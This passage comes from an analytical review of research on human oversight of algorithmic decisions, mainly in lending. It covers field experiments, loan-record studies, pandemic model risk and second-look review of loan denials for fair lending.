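Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since automated their analysis. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the results, and the researchers checked small samples. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only a small share of the results allowed the second comparison.

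The larger loss doesn't mean that people have become worse at working with AI, because the two analyses have overlapping margins of error and cover different kinds of software. The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds, while the new one covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. The update is therefore more relevant to a medical director who relies on an AI-written summary than to an underwriter who uses a traditional credit score.

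### What staged tasks miss

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that participants usually worked through about 30 cases in one session, without being told whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in those conditions, particularly when the AI also explained its advice. This suggests that people may need practice to learn when to trust software, but the evidence is tentative because none of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback.

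Real reviewers see thousands of cases, so they have more chance to learn than participants in an experiment. But their feedback is slow and incomplete, since a loan may take years to go bad. An experiment that doesn't tell participants how the loans turned out may therefore resemble real lending work more closely than it first appears.

The software in the lending experiment was wrong in 18% of cases, often enough to keep the specialists alert. The specialists also had no queue of several hundred files and no manager waiting for them to finish. An hour of paid decisions can't show how carefully they would read files on a Friday afternoon after months of the same work.

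The personal stakes were small too. A wrong decision cost the specialist 10 cents, whether or not they had followed the software. At work, employees can face personal consequences for departing from the software, as former naviHealth employees described. Such pressures could lead people who ignore advice in an experiment to follow it in the office. The professionals in the European study, who put their employer's interests first, might well follow the software if their employer made clear that it expected them to agree with it.

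In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the software.

The most important omission in both experiments, at least for lending, is contact with applicants. Reviewers could not phone an applicant or ask about a gap in employment, so they had almost no chance to gather the soft information that is the best argument for having human reviewers.

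## Field experiments: does discretion improve on the algorithm?

Some financial firms have let researchers run experiments on their real business, where, unlike in staged tasks, staff may know the customer and the firm loses money if a borrower doesn't pay. The firm or the researchers randomly choose who may override the software, who handles an application, or what a reviewer sees.

### A slider for trade credit

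When a supplier delivers goods and lets a shop pay for them next month, it is making a loan, called trade credit. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 suppliers that lent to almost 500,000 businesses this way. All the suppliers used Credit2B, a company that pools suppliers' payment records and feeds them to a neural network. For each customer, a supplier gets a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line, which is the most the customer should owe at any time.

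Credit managers at the suppliers could already lend more or less than the recommendation, but their employers limited this. Most used the Credit2B report in the paperwork for approving a loan, and some needed a senior manager's permission to lend a different amount. On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider, initially set to the recommended credit line. A credit manager who knew something about a customer could drag the slider towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive". The report then showed the new figure, so the paperwork was no longer an obstacle. Neither group knew about the experiment.

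Credit2B didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred its use from what suppliers lent. Before the experiment, the amount lent differed from the recommendation by about 51% on average in both groups. This gap then grew by about 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider. These suppliers made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores, without lending more overall.

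The main outcome was late payment, measured as the share of money not yet due in one month that had become 1 to 30 days late by the next. The researchers averaged this share over each supplier's customers, giving more weight to those with more credit in December 2018, and followed it through February 2019. The table compares suppliers that had the slider with the rest. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

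| Customers | Estimated change in late payment | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13% | −21% to −5% |
| Private companies without social media accounts | −18% | −28% to −8% |
| Private companies with social media accounts | −5% | −14% to +5% |
| Companies listed on a stock exchange | −1% | −9% to +6% |
| Companies with many suppliers | +25% | −4% to +54% |

The improvement came mainly from private companies without an account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. For the other private companies, the researchers detected little benefit from the credit managers' knowledge, perhaps because the model could already use public information about them. The companies without accounts made up only about 11% of the private-company loan records in one of the study's comparisons, so discretion helped in a fairly small part of the business.

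Some evidence suggests that the managers were using soft information. They had commented on 18% of the customers whose credit differed most from the recommendation, but only 6% of the others. One comment recorded a rumour that a customer had lost its own largest customer. Another contained an email from a customer's employee, who promised that "we will eventually pay you guys" because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start, but admitted that he was often asked to delay cashing his pay cheque. A credit manager could reasonably read that email as a reason to lend more or to stop lending.

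Late payment may have worsened among customers with many suppliers, though the margin of error includes no change. Orders also grew by an estimated 68% more for suppliers with the slider, but this estimate is very imprecise too. Costello and colleagues think some suppliers accepted slower payment to win sales from competitors. That would be a mistake by the model's standard, since it predicts only whether a customer will pay on time, but a supplier with a good profit margin might find the trade worthwhile. The order data cover each supplier's whole business, so they can't show whether the extra sales came from the customers who paid late.

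A payment that is two weeks late is also a much smaller problem than a default. Loans were less likely to end up with a collection agency, but two months is a short time to judge that. The researchers hadn't registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare, so the result for companies without social media is less certain than the overall result. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

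### Car loans decided by a person or a machine

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) analyses a much larger experiment, in which a car lender let software replace its underwriters for half of all applications. The lender buys loans from American car dealers. A dealer sends a buyer's application to several lenders, which bid for the loan, so an underwriter who asks for too high an interest rate often loses it to a competitor.

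From 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application to the software or a human underwriter, with a 50% chance of each. According to conference slides by Jansen and colleagues, about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to about 140,000 loans. Most were expensive loans to risky borrowers. The average interest rate was about 19%, and almost a quarter of the borrowers defaulted.

The software was fairly simple. It put facts such as credit score and income into a regression equation, a formula fitted to past loans, as Jansen and colleagues explain in their appendix. Human underwriters instead followed guidelines that used such facts to sort applicants into tiers, and everyone in a tier got the same interest rate. The software made the whole decision without an underwriter's review.

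The lender made about $2,640 in profit per $10,000 lent when a person had decided and $2,910 when the software had, a difference of 10.2%. These figures count money received later as worth less. The researchers estimated future payments on the roughly 40% of loans that borrowers were still repaying, but the software's advantage was nearly as large among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term fell within the study. The software's loans also defaulted less often, by 1.6 percentage points, or 6.8% in relative terms.

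The software set interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average. Higher rates normally make defaults more likely, because payments are higher and borrowers with better options go elsewhere. The lower default rate suggests that the software was better at judging risk. But some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more, so the result favors the lender more than its customers.

The lender randomly assigned applications to people or software, but the researchers could compare profits only on the loans it made. People and software may have approved different applicants or won different auctions, so the experiment compares two ways of running the business rather than two judgments of the same borrowers. The economist Sasha Indarte (2021), who discussed the paper at a conference, also wanted data on rejected applicants to help confirm that the assignment was random.

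### Bad incentives or hard cases?

Jansen and colleagues offer two explanations for why the underwriters did worse. The first is that the underwriters' interests differed from the lender's. According to Indarte, underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. So they had a reason to win auctions even when the loans weren't very profitable.

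The clearest evidence comes from a rule on loans to risky borrowers. If the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more interest. For a car worth $16,000, the limit was $20,000, so an underwriter could bid competitively on a loan of $19,900 but not on one of $20,100.

Human underwriters made a disproportionate number of loans just below the limit, to riskier borrowers and at lower interest rates. Jansen and colleagues report that after three years, the default rate on loans in this range was 8 percentage points (38%) lower when the software had made them. The software's profit advantage was also much larger in this range, at about 28%. The underwriters followed the rule, so a manager checking only for violations would have found nothing wrong.

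The second explanation is that people struggle to combine many facts about a complicated borrower. *Rise of the Machines* defines a loan as complex if the lender's earlier records make it hard to predict whether such a loan would default. It found that human underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters did much worse, while the software's results stayed fairly stable.

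If pay was the problem, the lender could keep its underwriters and change how it pays them, but that wouldn't help much if the problem was complexity. Indarte points out that the evidence doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because complex loans might also be easier to manipulate. She suggests checking whether underwriters bunched below the 125% limit more often with complex loans. She also asks whether they would beat the software at maximising their own pay, in which case they may have been skilled but pursuing a different goal from the lender's.

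### Why both results can be true

The slider experiment seems to favour human discretion and the car-loan experiment seems to count against it, but they made different comparisons. Costello and colleagues gave people more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation, while Jansen and colleagues compared software with people who had to judge the risk themselves.

A person who makes worse decisions than software can still improve the software's decisions by reviewing them. If an underwriter working alone gets 150 of 1,000 applications wrong and software gets 100 wrong, replacing the underwriter with the software prevents 50 errors. But if the underwriter instead reviews the software's decisions, fixing 30 errors and wrongly changing 10 correct decisions, the total falls further, to 80. The car-loan experiment can't rule this out, because nobody reviewed the software's decisions.

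In the slider experiment, a little more discretion helped on average. But people made the final decision in both groups of suppliers, and both groups departed from the recommendation, so the experiment also doesn't prove that discretion improves on the algorithm. A supplier that followed the recommendation every time might have done better or worse than either group.

The people in the two experiments also had different information. A supplier's credit manager may have dealt with a customer for years and heard about problems before they reached any database, while a car underwriter mostly saw an application from a stranger. *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft by Jansen and colleagues, notes that dealers sometimes passed on details that helped a buyer get credit. But dealers are not neutral sources, because they want to sell the car.

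This matters for banks that send unclear cases to an underwriter, as the German banks do with their yellow lights. A case can be hard for software because a person knows something that the data leave out, or because the outcome is hard for anyone to predict. The suppliers' discretion helped most with companies that left few public traces, which fits the first kind. The complex car loans, where people did worst, look more like the second. A bank would therefore do better to refer cases where the underwriter can learn something new, such as by calling the applicant, than to refer every case with an uncertain score.

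Competition seems to have made people more generous in both experiments. The supplier stood to gain the extra sales, but in the car-loan experiment the underwriter got paid for the contract while the lender bore most of the risk.

### When the algorithm contradicts itself

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, compared people alone, an algorithm alone and the two together, which the other two experiments did not do. Evaluators assessed loan applications with either limited or extensive information about the applicant, and some also saw an explanation of the algorithm's recommendation. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, though the size of the benefit varied with what the evaluators could see.

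The algorithm was already very accurate, so agreeing with it was usually right. Lu told ASU News that the improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which an evaluator corrected the algorithm's mistake. Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons did not override it much more often, but their overrides were more likely to fix a mistake.

The evaluators benefited from noticing when the algorithm highlighted factors that seemed inconsistent. For example, it might recommend refusing a woman a loan but highlight her steady income, the small size of the loan and her record of paying on time. Those are all reasons to lend to her, so something may have gone wrong. An evaluator who saw only the recommendation would miss this clue, but one who also sees the factors can tell that the file deserves another look, even without being better than the algorithm at predicting repayment.

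This method can miss errors in the data. If a credit limit is unreported, for example, the algorithm's reasons can be consistent with its recommendation even though both are wrong. Someone has to check the data to find that mistake.

Wang and colleagues also found that evaluators whose judgment differed more from the algorithm's disagreed with it more often, but this difference didn't improve the final decisions. Too much disagreement made the decisions worse. So a lender can't improve its reviews just by hiring people whose judgment differs from the algorithm's or by telling reviewers to object more often. When evaluators disagreed in the right cases, they mainly reduced wrongful refusals, without significantly increasing loans to people who later defaulted.

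*Better together: How AI plus people improves some decision-making* (W. P. Carey School, 2025) describes a related experiment at an online microlender in China, for which Lu and Zhang reported actual default rates. The lender's loan officers normally saw 12 facts about each applicant, such as income and payment history. In the version with rich information, they saw about 60 more, including phone use, alcohol purchases and visits to shopping centres and hospitals.

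| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Loan officers, before the lender introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Loan officers with rich information | 10.6% |
| AI alone with rich information | 5.2% |
| Loan officers with rich information, the AI and its explanations | 3.1% |

Adding a loan officer to the AI reduced defaults from 52 to 31 per 1,000 loans, but only when the officers had both the rich information and the explanations. Lu thinks the extra information made the officers think more carefully. The explanations also helped them reduce a bias against women, which arose because the AI had treated online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness and men play more.

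These results are much more favourable to human review than most of the laboratory evidence, but a default rate covers only the loans that a lender makes. Officers could also lower it simply by refusing more applicants, including some who would have repaid. A full assessment of the improvement would need to compare how many applicants each arrangement approved.

Reviewers also have to be willing to read the explanations. *Preference for Explainable AI* reports a staged lending task in which people whose bonus depended on repayment asked for the AI's predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal a penalty for women or non-white applicants.

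A trial at a commercial bank may provide better numbers. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su and colleagues, 2025) is a registered plan to study 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications, with some officers given an AI assistant trained on the bank's past loans. The researchers will record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final decision, so they can see where the decision differs from either assessment. They also plan to measure approval rates, but will track repayment only on approved loans, so wrongful refusals will again be hard to count. The trial is due to run until September 2027.

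### Better advice or more persuasive advice?

A human reviewer can also change how customers react to a decision, even if the decision is no better. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering a new investment in personal loans for its customers.

The researchers built a machine learning model that advised on which loans to invest in. They showed its advice to the bank's advisers, who had the final say. The advisers significantly changed the type of advice, so they weren't rubber stamps, but its average quality stayed about the same.

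The researchers then approached customers visiting a branch and gave them money to invest. Each customer made initial decisions, received advice and made a final choice. The researchers randomly gave each customer advice from the AI alone, advice from an adviser working with the AI, or the same joint advice presented as coming from a human adviser.

Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's own advice, especially for riskier investments. Knowing that the adviser had used AI made no significant difference, though one would expect it to make customers follow the joint advice more if they believed that a person and a machine together gave better advice than a person alone. An additional online experiment suggested that emotional trust explained the preference for joint advice. People felt more comfortable with advice when a human had taken part, whether or not they thought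 this made it more accurate.

The bank's customers earned more because this extra trust led them to follow the advice more closely. A human adviser can therefore be useful without improving the advice, if people would otherwise ignore a good recommendation. But the same trust could make people follow bad advice, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a human's final say can overcome customers' resistance to algorithms "for better or worse".

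The customers were free to ignore the advice, whereas a borrower or patient who receives a denial can only accept or challenge it. If a doctor's name on a denial letter has a similar effect, patients may be less likely to appeal, including those whose denials are wrong. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and a patient with a large bill has more reason to be suspicious than a customer investing the researchers' money. An insurer could test it by randomly varying how clearly its letters describe the doctor's part in the decision and comparing appeal rates.

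## Loan records: when officers' overrides add or lose money

Most experiments test one change at a time, whereas a lender's records cover every decision its officers made in a year. Researchers can use these records to see when overrides tend to go well or badly. But nobody assigned the cases at random, so researchers have to make assumptions about what would have happened without the officer, and those assumptions can determine the result.

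### A lender that brought people back

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made its decisions until 2020, and AI alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired new officers to make the final decisions after seeing the AI's recommendations.

The company was reacting to a regulatory cap on interest rates, not to a wave of bad loans. Under the cap, it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the expected losses. The AI then turned down so many applicants that the business struggled to grow, so part of the officers' job was to find more people to lend to.

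The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, and it suggests an amount, interest rate and term even when it recommends a denial. An officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes, joined by the customer officer who handled the application. The officer can ask about anything that looks odd, which most of the reviewers described so far could not do.

The study covers 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended denying 61% of them, so these officers were not rubber stamps. But 61% is a share of approved loans, while an override rate is a share of the AI's denial recommendations. Suppose the AI recommends denying 800 of 1,000 applicants, and officers approve 234 of those 800 and 150 of the other 200. The AI would have denied 61% of the approved loans, but officers would have overridden only 29% of its denials. The real override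 rate could be higher or lower, because the study doesn't include applications that officers turned down.

Officers were also more generous than the AI about terms. On average they approved a credit line of about 162,000 yuan (roughly $22,000) for 25 months at 14.5% interest. The AI's suggestions averaged 127,000 yuan, 17 months and 18.2%.

### Comparing the officer's loan with the AI's

Chen and colleagues know what the company earned on each loan, but must estimate what it would have earned under the terms the AI suggested. In their worked example, the AI suggested a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan and repaid it within a year. The company's profit was 5,933 yuan after discounting later payments.

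The AI's limit was half the officer's, so the researchers assume the borrower would have drawn half as much, 50,000 yuan, and repaid it on the same schedule. At the AI's interest rate, the profit would have been 3,491 yuan. The officer therefore added 2,442 yuan in profit, or 2.4% of the amount actually borrowed.

This result depends heavily on how much the borrower is assumed to draw. If the borrower had drawn the full 100,000 yuan allowed by the AI's limit, the profit on the AI's terms would have been about 6,980 yuan, and the officer's decision would have cost the company about 1,050 yuan.

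Across all the loans, officers' decisions earned less than the AI's terms by an average of 0.5% of the amount borrowed. The median difference was close to zero and officers did better on 52% of loans, but a few large losses pulled the average down. On the worst 1% of loans, officers did worse than the AI's terms by at least 27% of the amount borrowed, while on the best 1% they did better by at least 11%.

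A newer version of the analysis, in slides for *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reverses the average result. The company might never have found borrowers willing to pay the AI's high rates, so for loans the AI would have denied, the slides use the average rate on the previous month's loans instead of the AI's rate. With the same loans and officer decisions, officers gained 0.2% on average and came out ahead on 57% of loans.

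Both versions have a bigger problem with the loans that the AI would have denied. They assume that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. Suppose the AI recommends denying a loan, and its suggested limit is half the officer's. The officer lends 100,000 yuan anyway, and the borrower repays nothing. The calculation counts a loss of 50,000 yuan against the AI, although the company would have lost nothing if it had followed the AI's recommendation. The averages therefore can't show whether the officers were right to override the denials.

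### What made the officers' decisions better or worse

The study is more informative about which circumstances helped or hurt officers' decisions. Chen and colleagues compared loans approved by the same officer, so the results don't simply reflect weaker officers getting harder cases or working later. The table gives their 2025 estimates. An effect of +1 means the officer's decision earned 1,000 yuan more per 100,000 borrowed than the AI's terms would have.

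| Circumstance | Share of loans | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention support from the borrower's family | 8% | +0.86 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit | 8% | +0.60 |
| Notes are unusually long | 27% | +0.52 |
| Notes discuss suppliers or customers | 2% | +0.51 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Borrower has unpaid loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.39 |
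| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.05 |
| Interest rate is no higher than the customer officer suggested | 17% | −0.93 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans that day than is usual by that hour | 55% | −0.70 |
| Officer has seen few recent loans in the borrower's industry | 22% | −0.68 |
| Approval came in the last working hour on Friday | 3% | −0.63 |
| Approval came in the half hour before dinner | 8% | −0.37 |
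| Approval came in the busiest hours of the day | 26% | −0.24 |

The study uses the notes to measure soft information. In one case, the borrower had a lawsuit pending, which looks bad in a database, but the officer noted that he was the plaintiff. In another, the borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest. An officer can learn such things in a half-hour conversation. But officers write these notes to justify a loan they have decided to make, so a note may be long partly because the applicant was strong and gave the officer plenty to write about.

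Personal connections and targets had the opposite effect. A large screen at the company showed every officer's approvals in real time, and officers did worse when they were behind. The result for low interest rates is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues treat a low rate as a sign that the officer was doing a co-worker a favour, but a low rate also reduces profit directly.

Officers had the most trouble with borrowers who had other unpaid loans. The 2025 paper attributes this to complexity, since the officer has to work out how several debts affect one another. The 2026 slides attribute it to algorithm aversion, because officers ignored the AI where it had an advantage. The loan records fit both explanations. The slides also report that officers did worse when they asked the borrower for data that the AI had already processed.

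The evidence on fatigue is less certain. The effects of the busiest hours and the half hour before dinner were small, and no longer statistically significant once the researchers included all the circumstances together. But *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) found a similar pattern at an American credit union, where lending based on soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy. Loumioti told MIT Sloan that such information generally improves credit decisions, but that limits on officers' attention and thinking can counter the benefit.

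The estimates in the table also depend on how much borrowers would have drawn under the AI's limit. One test in the slides assumes they would have drawn the same amount as before, up to that limit. In that test, the effects of fatigue and most of the benefits of soft information are too small to distinguish from zero. The harm from shared origins, from falling behind colleagues and from borrowers' other debts remains. The study therefore has stronger evidence about what makes officers' decisions worse than about what makes them better. Even in the main analysis, these circumstances together explain only about 3% of the variation between loans.

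### Changing what officers are paid for

Until July 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating its officers, though those who approved more loans were likely to get higher bonuses. It then started to give equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's loans from the previous 12 months.

Favouritism seems to have fallen. The effect of an officer and borrower sharing a home province shrank from −1.6 points in the first half of the year to −0.4, which is not statistically different from zero. Notes about family support became more informative, with their effect rising from +0.4 to +1.3 points, perhaps because officers now had more reason to check whether the support was real.

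Other problems got worse. The harm from falling behind colleagues nearly doubled, from −0.5 to −1.0, probably because the number of loans still counted for half of the evaluation and the screen was still on the wall. The effect of other unpaid loans doubled from −1.0 to −2.0, and the busiest hours, which had made no difference before, now had an effect of −0.65 points. Chen and colleagues think that caring about quality made each decision more tiring. If so, a lender that raises its standards also has to give officers more time per case.

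This was a before-and-after comparison at one company, so something else may have changed in July. The study also left out loans that had not reached the end of their term, which probably excluded more of the later loans.

At one large American commercial bank, by contrast, incentives pushed reviewers towards caution. The bank judged the managers who reviewed credit ratings by how much risk it took on, and other employees were responsible for finding new business. *Managers Versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) examined 37,449 ratings that the bank gave its business customers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard rated each customer's risk from 1 to 15, and a manager could then change the rating. According to the published counts, managers changed 45% of the ratings. They rated the customer as riskier in 28% of all cases and safer in 17%.

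This is a true override rate, because the count includes the ratings that managers left alone. It would alarm an examiner of credit card lending, but a reviewer has far more to consider in a large business loan. It is unknown whether the changes improved the ratings, because only 359 of the ratings ended in a default and Harding and Vasconcelos didn't try to judge the managers' accuracy.

A program trained on the bank's data to imitate the managers matched their final ratings 96% of the time, compared with 55% for the scorecard. Many of the overrides must have followed regular patterns that the scorecard missed, although the program may also have partly learned to recognise individual customers, since the average customer appears in the data about eight times. If a manager makes the same correction every week and it proves right, the bank could build it into the scorecard and leave the manager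 more time for unusual cases.

### Why officers lose to a model

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, looked more closely at how officers go wrong. The study used more than 30,000 loans that another Chinese small-business lender made between 2011 and 2015. The lender had no scoring algorithm and assigned applicants to officers at random. It charged every borrower about the same interest rate, so officers mainly decided how much to lend.

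Liu trained a machine learning model on some of the loans to predict repayment. For the rest, Liu reassigned the amounts that officers had lent each month, giving the largest loans to the borrowers the model rated safest. The estimated profit was 21.5% of the money lent, compared with 15.6% for the officers and 13.5% for a simpler linear model similar to a traditional scorecard. Officers who can improve on an old scorecard may therefore still do worse than a newer model.

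Liu then trained a separate model to imitate each officer's use of the recorded data. According to these models, officers relied on 25 to 56 variables, while 147 were useful in the repayment model. Officers also tended to consider each fact separately. They might know that education and industry both matter, for example, without noticing that education matters more in some industries than in others.

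Officers also overreacted to alarming figures, such as a very large drop in cash flow, and lent too little to borrowers who had them. These figures are real warning signs, since 28% of borrowers who defaulted had at least one, compared with 16% of those who repaid. More experienced officers overreacted just as much, and possibly more.

But the same figures made officers better at gathering soft information. Officers could phone the borrower, a relative or a colleague, and look at photographs of the business. Liu treats the part of each decision that the recorded data can't explain as a measure of what officers learned this way. That part helped predict profit, and it predicted repayment better when the file contained an alarming figure. Officers also spent 13% more time on these files.

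Hiding alarming figures from officers might make their calculations more accurate but remove their cue to call and ask about them. A lender could instead let the model decide how much a drop in cash flow matters on average and have the officer find out why it happened. Liu also trained the model on decisions by the officers who were best at gathering soft information, and estimates that this version did better than either the officers or the original model alone.

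### When conditions change

A model learns from past loans, so it can fail when conditions change suddenly. *Models behaving badly*, a paper in the Review of Finance, calls this danger "model risk" and uses the start of the pandemic in March 2020 as its example. Keeping human underwriters might protect a lender from this risk, even if they add nothing in a normal year.

Khoei (2025) tested this idea with American car loans in *When Models Fail*. Lenders that package their loans for sale to investors must report whether a person or an automated system approved each one. Capital One and Ford Credit automated nearly all their decisions, while Nissan's finance company had people make more than half.

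Lenders usually automate the easy cases, so directly comparing automated and human-reviewed loans would be unfair. But at Nissan and Volkswagen, the chance of automatic approval jumped at certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. Borrowers just above and just below these cut-offs were otherwise similar, so Khoei compared how their loans turned out.

Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. Among loans made after it began, automated ones were more likely to default, by 3.6 percentage points within one year, 9.1 within two and 14.3 within three. The gap later narrowed, possibly because lenders had updated their models with newer data.

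These estimates are surprisingly large, since only 2.7% of all loans near the cut-offs defaulted within three years. The cut-offs changed the type of review for only about 8 in 100 borrowers, and the method attributes the whole difference between the two sides of the cut-offs to those borrowers. A gap of 1 percentage point therefore becomes an estimate of more than 10 percentage points. If the cut-offs affected anything else after the pandemic began, the method would magnify that effect too.

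Khoei compared lenders and found a smaller difference in the same direction. After the pandemic began, the three-year default rate rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that used both methods, with the increase concentrated among borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores. The lenders may also have differed in other ways.

Khoei thinks human underwriters realised that government relief had temporarily raised many people's credit scores, and that they expected layoffs in the hardest-hit industries. The loan terms are consistent with this, since the loans people approved became smaller and shorter compared with automated loans, and covered less of the car's value. But the records don't include the underwriters' reasoning.

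The automated system also sent these underwriters cases it could not settle, rather than recommendations to check, and they judged those cases without seeing everything that had gone into its assessment. The study therefore supports keeping people who can decide a case themselves. An underwriter used to approving whatever the screen suggests might have repeated the model's mistakes.

### When discretion is worth paying for

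The profit figures from the Zhejiang lender leave out the officers' pay. The average officer approved about 790 loans in 2024. If each decision added 1,044 yuan, the estimate in the 2026 slides, an officer would bring in roughly 830,000 yuan (about $115,000) a year, which would probably cover the salary and the time spent on meetings. Using the 2025 paper's figure, a loss of 223 yuan per decision, the officer would cost the company about 180,000 yuan a year before salary.

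The lender could find out whether overrides add or lose money by letting the AI make the final decision for a random sample of applicants and comparing profit per application with that of the other applicants, including what it earns on money it doesn't lend. Like Jansen and colleagues' car-loan experiment, this would avoid guessing what a different decision would have earned.

Borrowers may benefit even if the lender doesn't. More than 11,000 of the loans in the study went to applicants the AI would have refused, and officers generally charged less than the AI suggested. Applicants who repay are better off because an officer made the decision, but those who default may not be.

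In the meantime, the lender could assign applicants from an officer's home province to someone else, take down the screen, and rely more on the AI's terms for borrowers with several other debts. Officers could then spend their half hour finding out what isn't in the data, such as why someone is suing the applicant. The American bank's experience suggests that officers also shouldn't be judged on how many loans they approve, though judging them only on losses would push them towards refusal.

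The protection human review offers in a crisis is harder to value, because it may be worth nothing for years and then a great deal when a crisis comes. Khoei found that during the pandemic, lenders that used both automated and human review moved only about 2.6% of their loans from automated to human decisions. Their underwriters were already busy, and training new ones takes time, so a lender that wants this protection has to employ enough trained underwriters before a crisis starts.

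## Second-look review of loan denials as a fair-lending safeguard

The Zhejiang lender let officers reverse the AI's denials because it wanted more customers. American lenders often reconsider denials to make sure they haven't treated applicants differently because of race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. In a second-look review, someone goes over an application marked for denial before the decision becomes final. The applicant doesn't have to request the review, as they would an appeal, and may never learn that it happened.

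### How a second look works

Suppose an underwriter decides to refuse the woman with a score of 650. Instead of sending her a notice, he passes her file to a second reviewer, who might be a senior underwriter, a compliance officer or a committee. The second reviewer can approve the loan, ask her for more information or confirm the denial. The lender must complete all this within the 30 days it has to notify her.

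A busy lender can't fully review every denial. In an online discussion among bank compliance staff, one participant's bank received about 2,000 applications a month just for car loans made through dealers. If it denied 800 of them and each review took 15 minutes, that would take 200 hours a month, more than one full-time job. Witmer (2019), in *Second Review of Denied Loans*, recommends a quick check of all denials to pick out the marginal ones for full review.

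FDIC's *Fair Lending — Appendix*, the August 2025 guidance for its examiners, lists signs that a denial was marginal. The applicant may have come close to the requirement she failed, or the underwriter may have decided unusually fast or not tried to get a missing document. Another underwriter might have believed her explanation for a gap in employment. A denial can also be marginal when the problem looks serious but is easy to fix. For example, a woman who earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,500 towards debts spends 50% of her income on them, which is well over a 36% limit. If she could use her savings to pay off a car loan and credit cards that take $700 of that, she would be at exactly 36%.

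The second reviewer also needs to see other applicants' files. Rocky P (2017), in *Opportunity for Co-borrowers w/insuff credit*, another post by a compliance specialist, warns against merely confirming the first underwriter's decision. Refusing someone with a credit score of 590 may look reasonable to a reviewer who doesn't know that the bank approved a similar applicant with 580. A reviewer who sees only the refused file and the first underwriter's reasons could easily rubber-stamp the refusal.

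### Why regulators recommended it

Mortgage data released in October 1991 showed that American lenders denied black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white ones. To find out whether credit risk explained this, the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the files of 1,013 minority and 3,123 other applicants from about 130 lenders. Differences in debts, wealth, credit history, income stability and other factors explained much of the gap but not all of it. Minority applicants with the same credit characteristics as the average white applicant would have been denied 17% of the time, compared with 11% for white applicants.

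Lenders treated very strong and very weak applicants of all races about equally. Treatment differed mostly among people with some flaw in their credit record, who can often get a loan if the lender makes an effort. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Policy Statement on Fair Mortgage Lending Practices* (1992) tentatively suggested that applicants of different races did not benefit equally from such efforts. A loan officer might ask one applicant to explain a late payment and refuse another without asking.

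The regulators therefore suggested that lenders have an independent person review minority applications that the first underwriter wanted to deny. A recent Justice Department settlement had included a similar "review underwriter". The agencies then issued a general *Policy Statement on Discrimination in Lending* (1994) and joint examination procedures. The FDIC's current guidance derives from those procedures. Second-look review has remained voluntary.

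### Giving a second look only to some groups

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The FDIC allows a lender to compare proposed denials of applicants from a protected group with approvals of similarly qualified people outside it. But the review must apply the same standards to everyone. If a lender says its program exists to apply "different standards or efforts" for a particular racial group, the FDIC treats this as overt evidence of discrimination.

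The word "efforts" makes this line hard to draw, because a second look is itself an extra effort. Suppose a bank is about to refuse loans to a black man and a white man because each has an unexplained gap in employment. The second reviewer phones only the black applicant, who has a good explanation and gets the loan. The bank would have accepted the same explanation from the white applicant, but the reviewer never asked him. Sending every marginal denial through the same review avoids this problem, and the bank can still check the results for differences between groups. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so a credit card company that wanted to select files by race would have to guess from names and addresses.

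Approving an application on second look can also lead examiners to question the denials the lender left in place. If a reviewer approves a white applicant who scored 640, below the cut-off, FDIC examiners can look at minority applicants with scores of 640 or higher whom the lender refused and ask whether the reason for that approval also applied to them. Examiners accept that two underwriters may reasonably disagree about applicants with different strengths, but they are skeptical of a "gut feeling" unless the lender can name a specific fact behind it. Reviewers can therefore use soft information, but they should write it down.

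### What a lender can keep private

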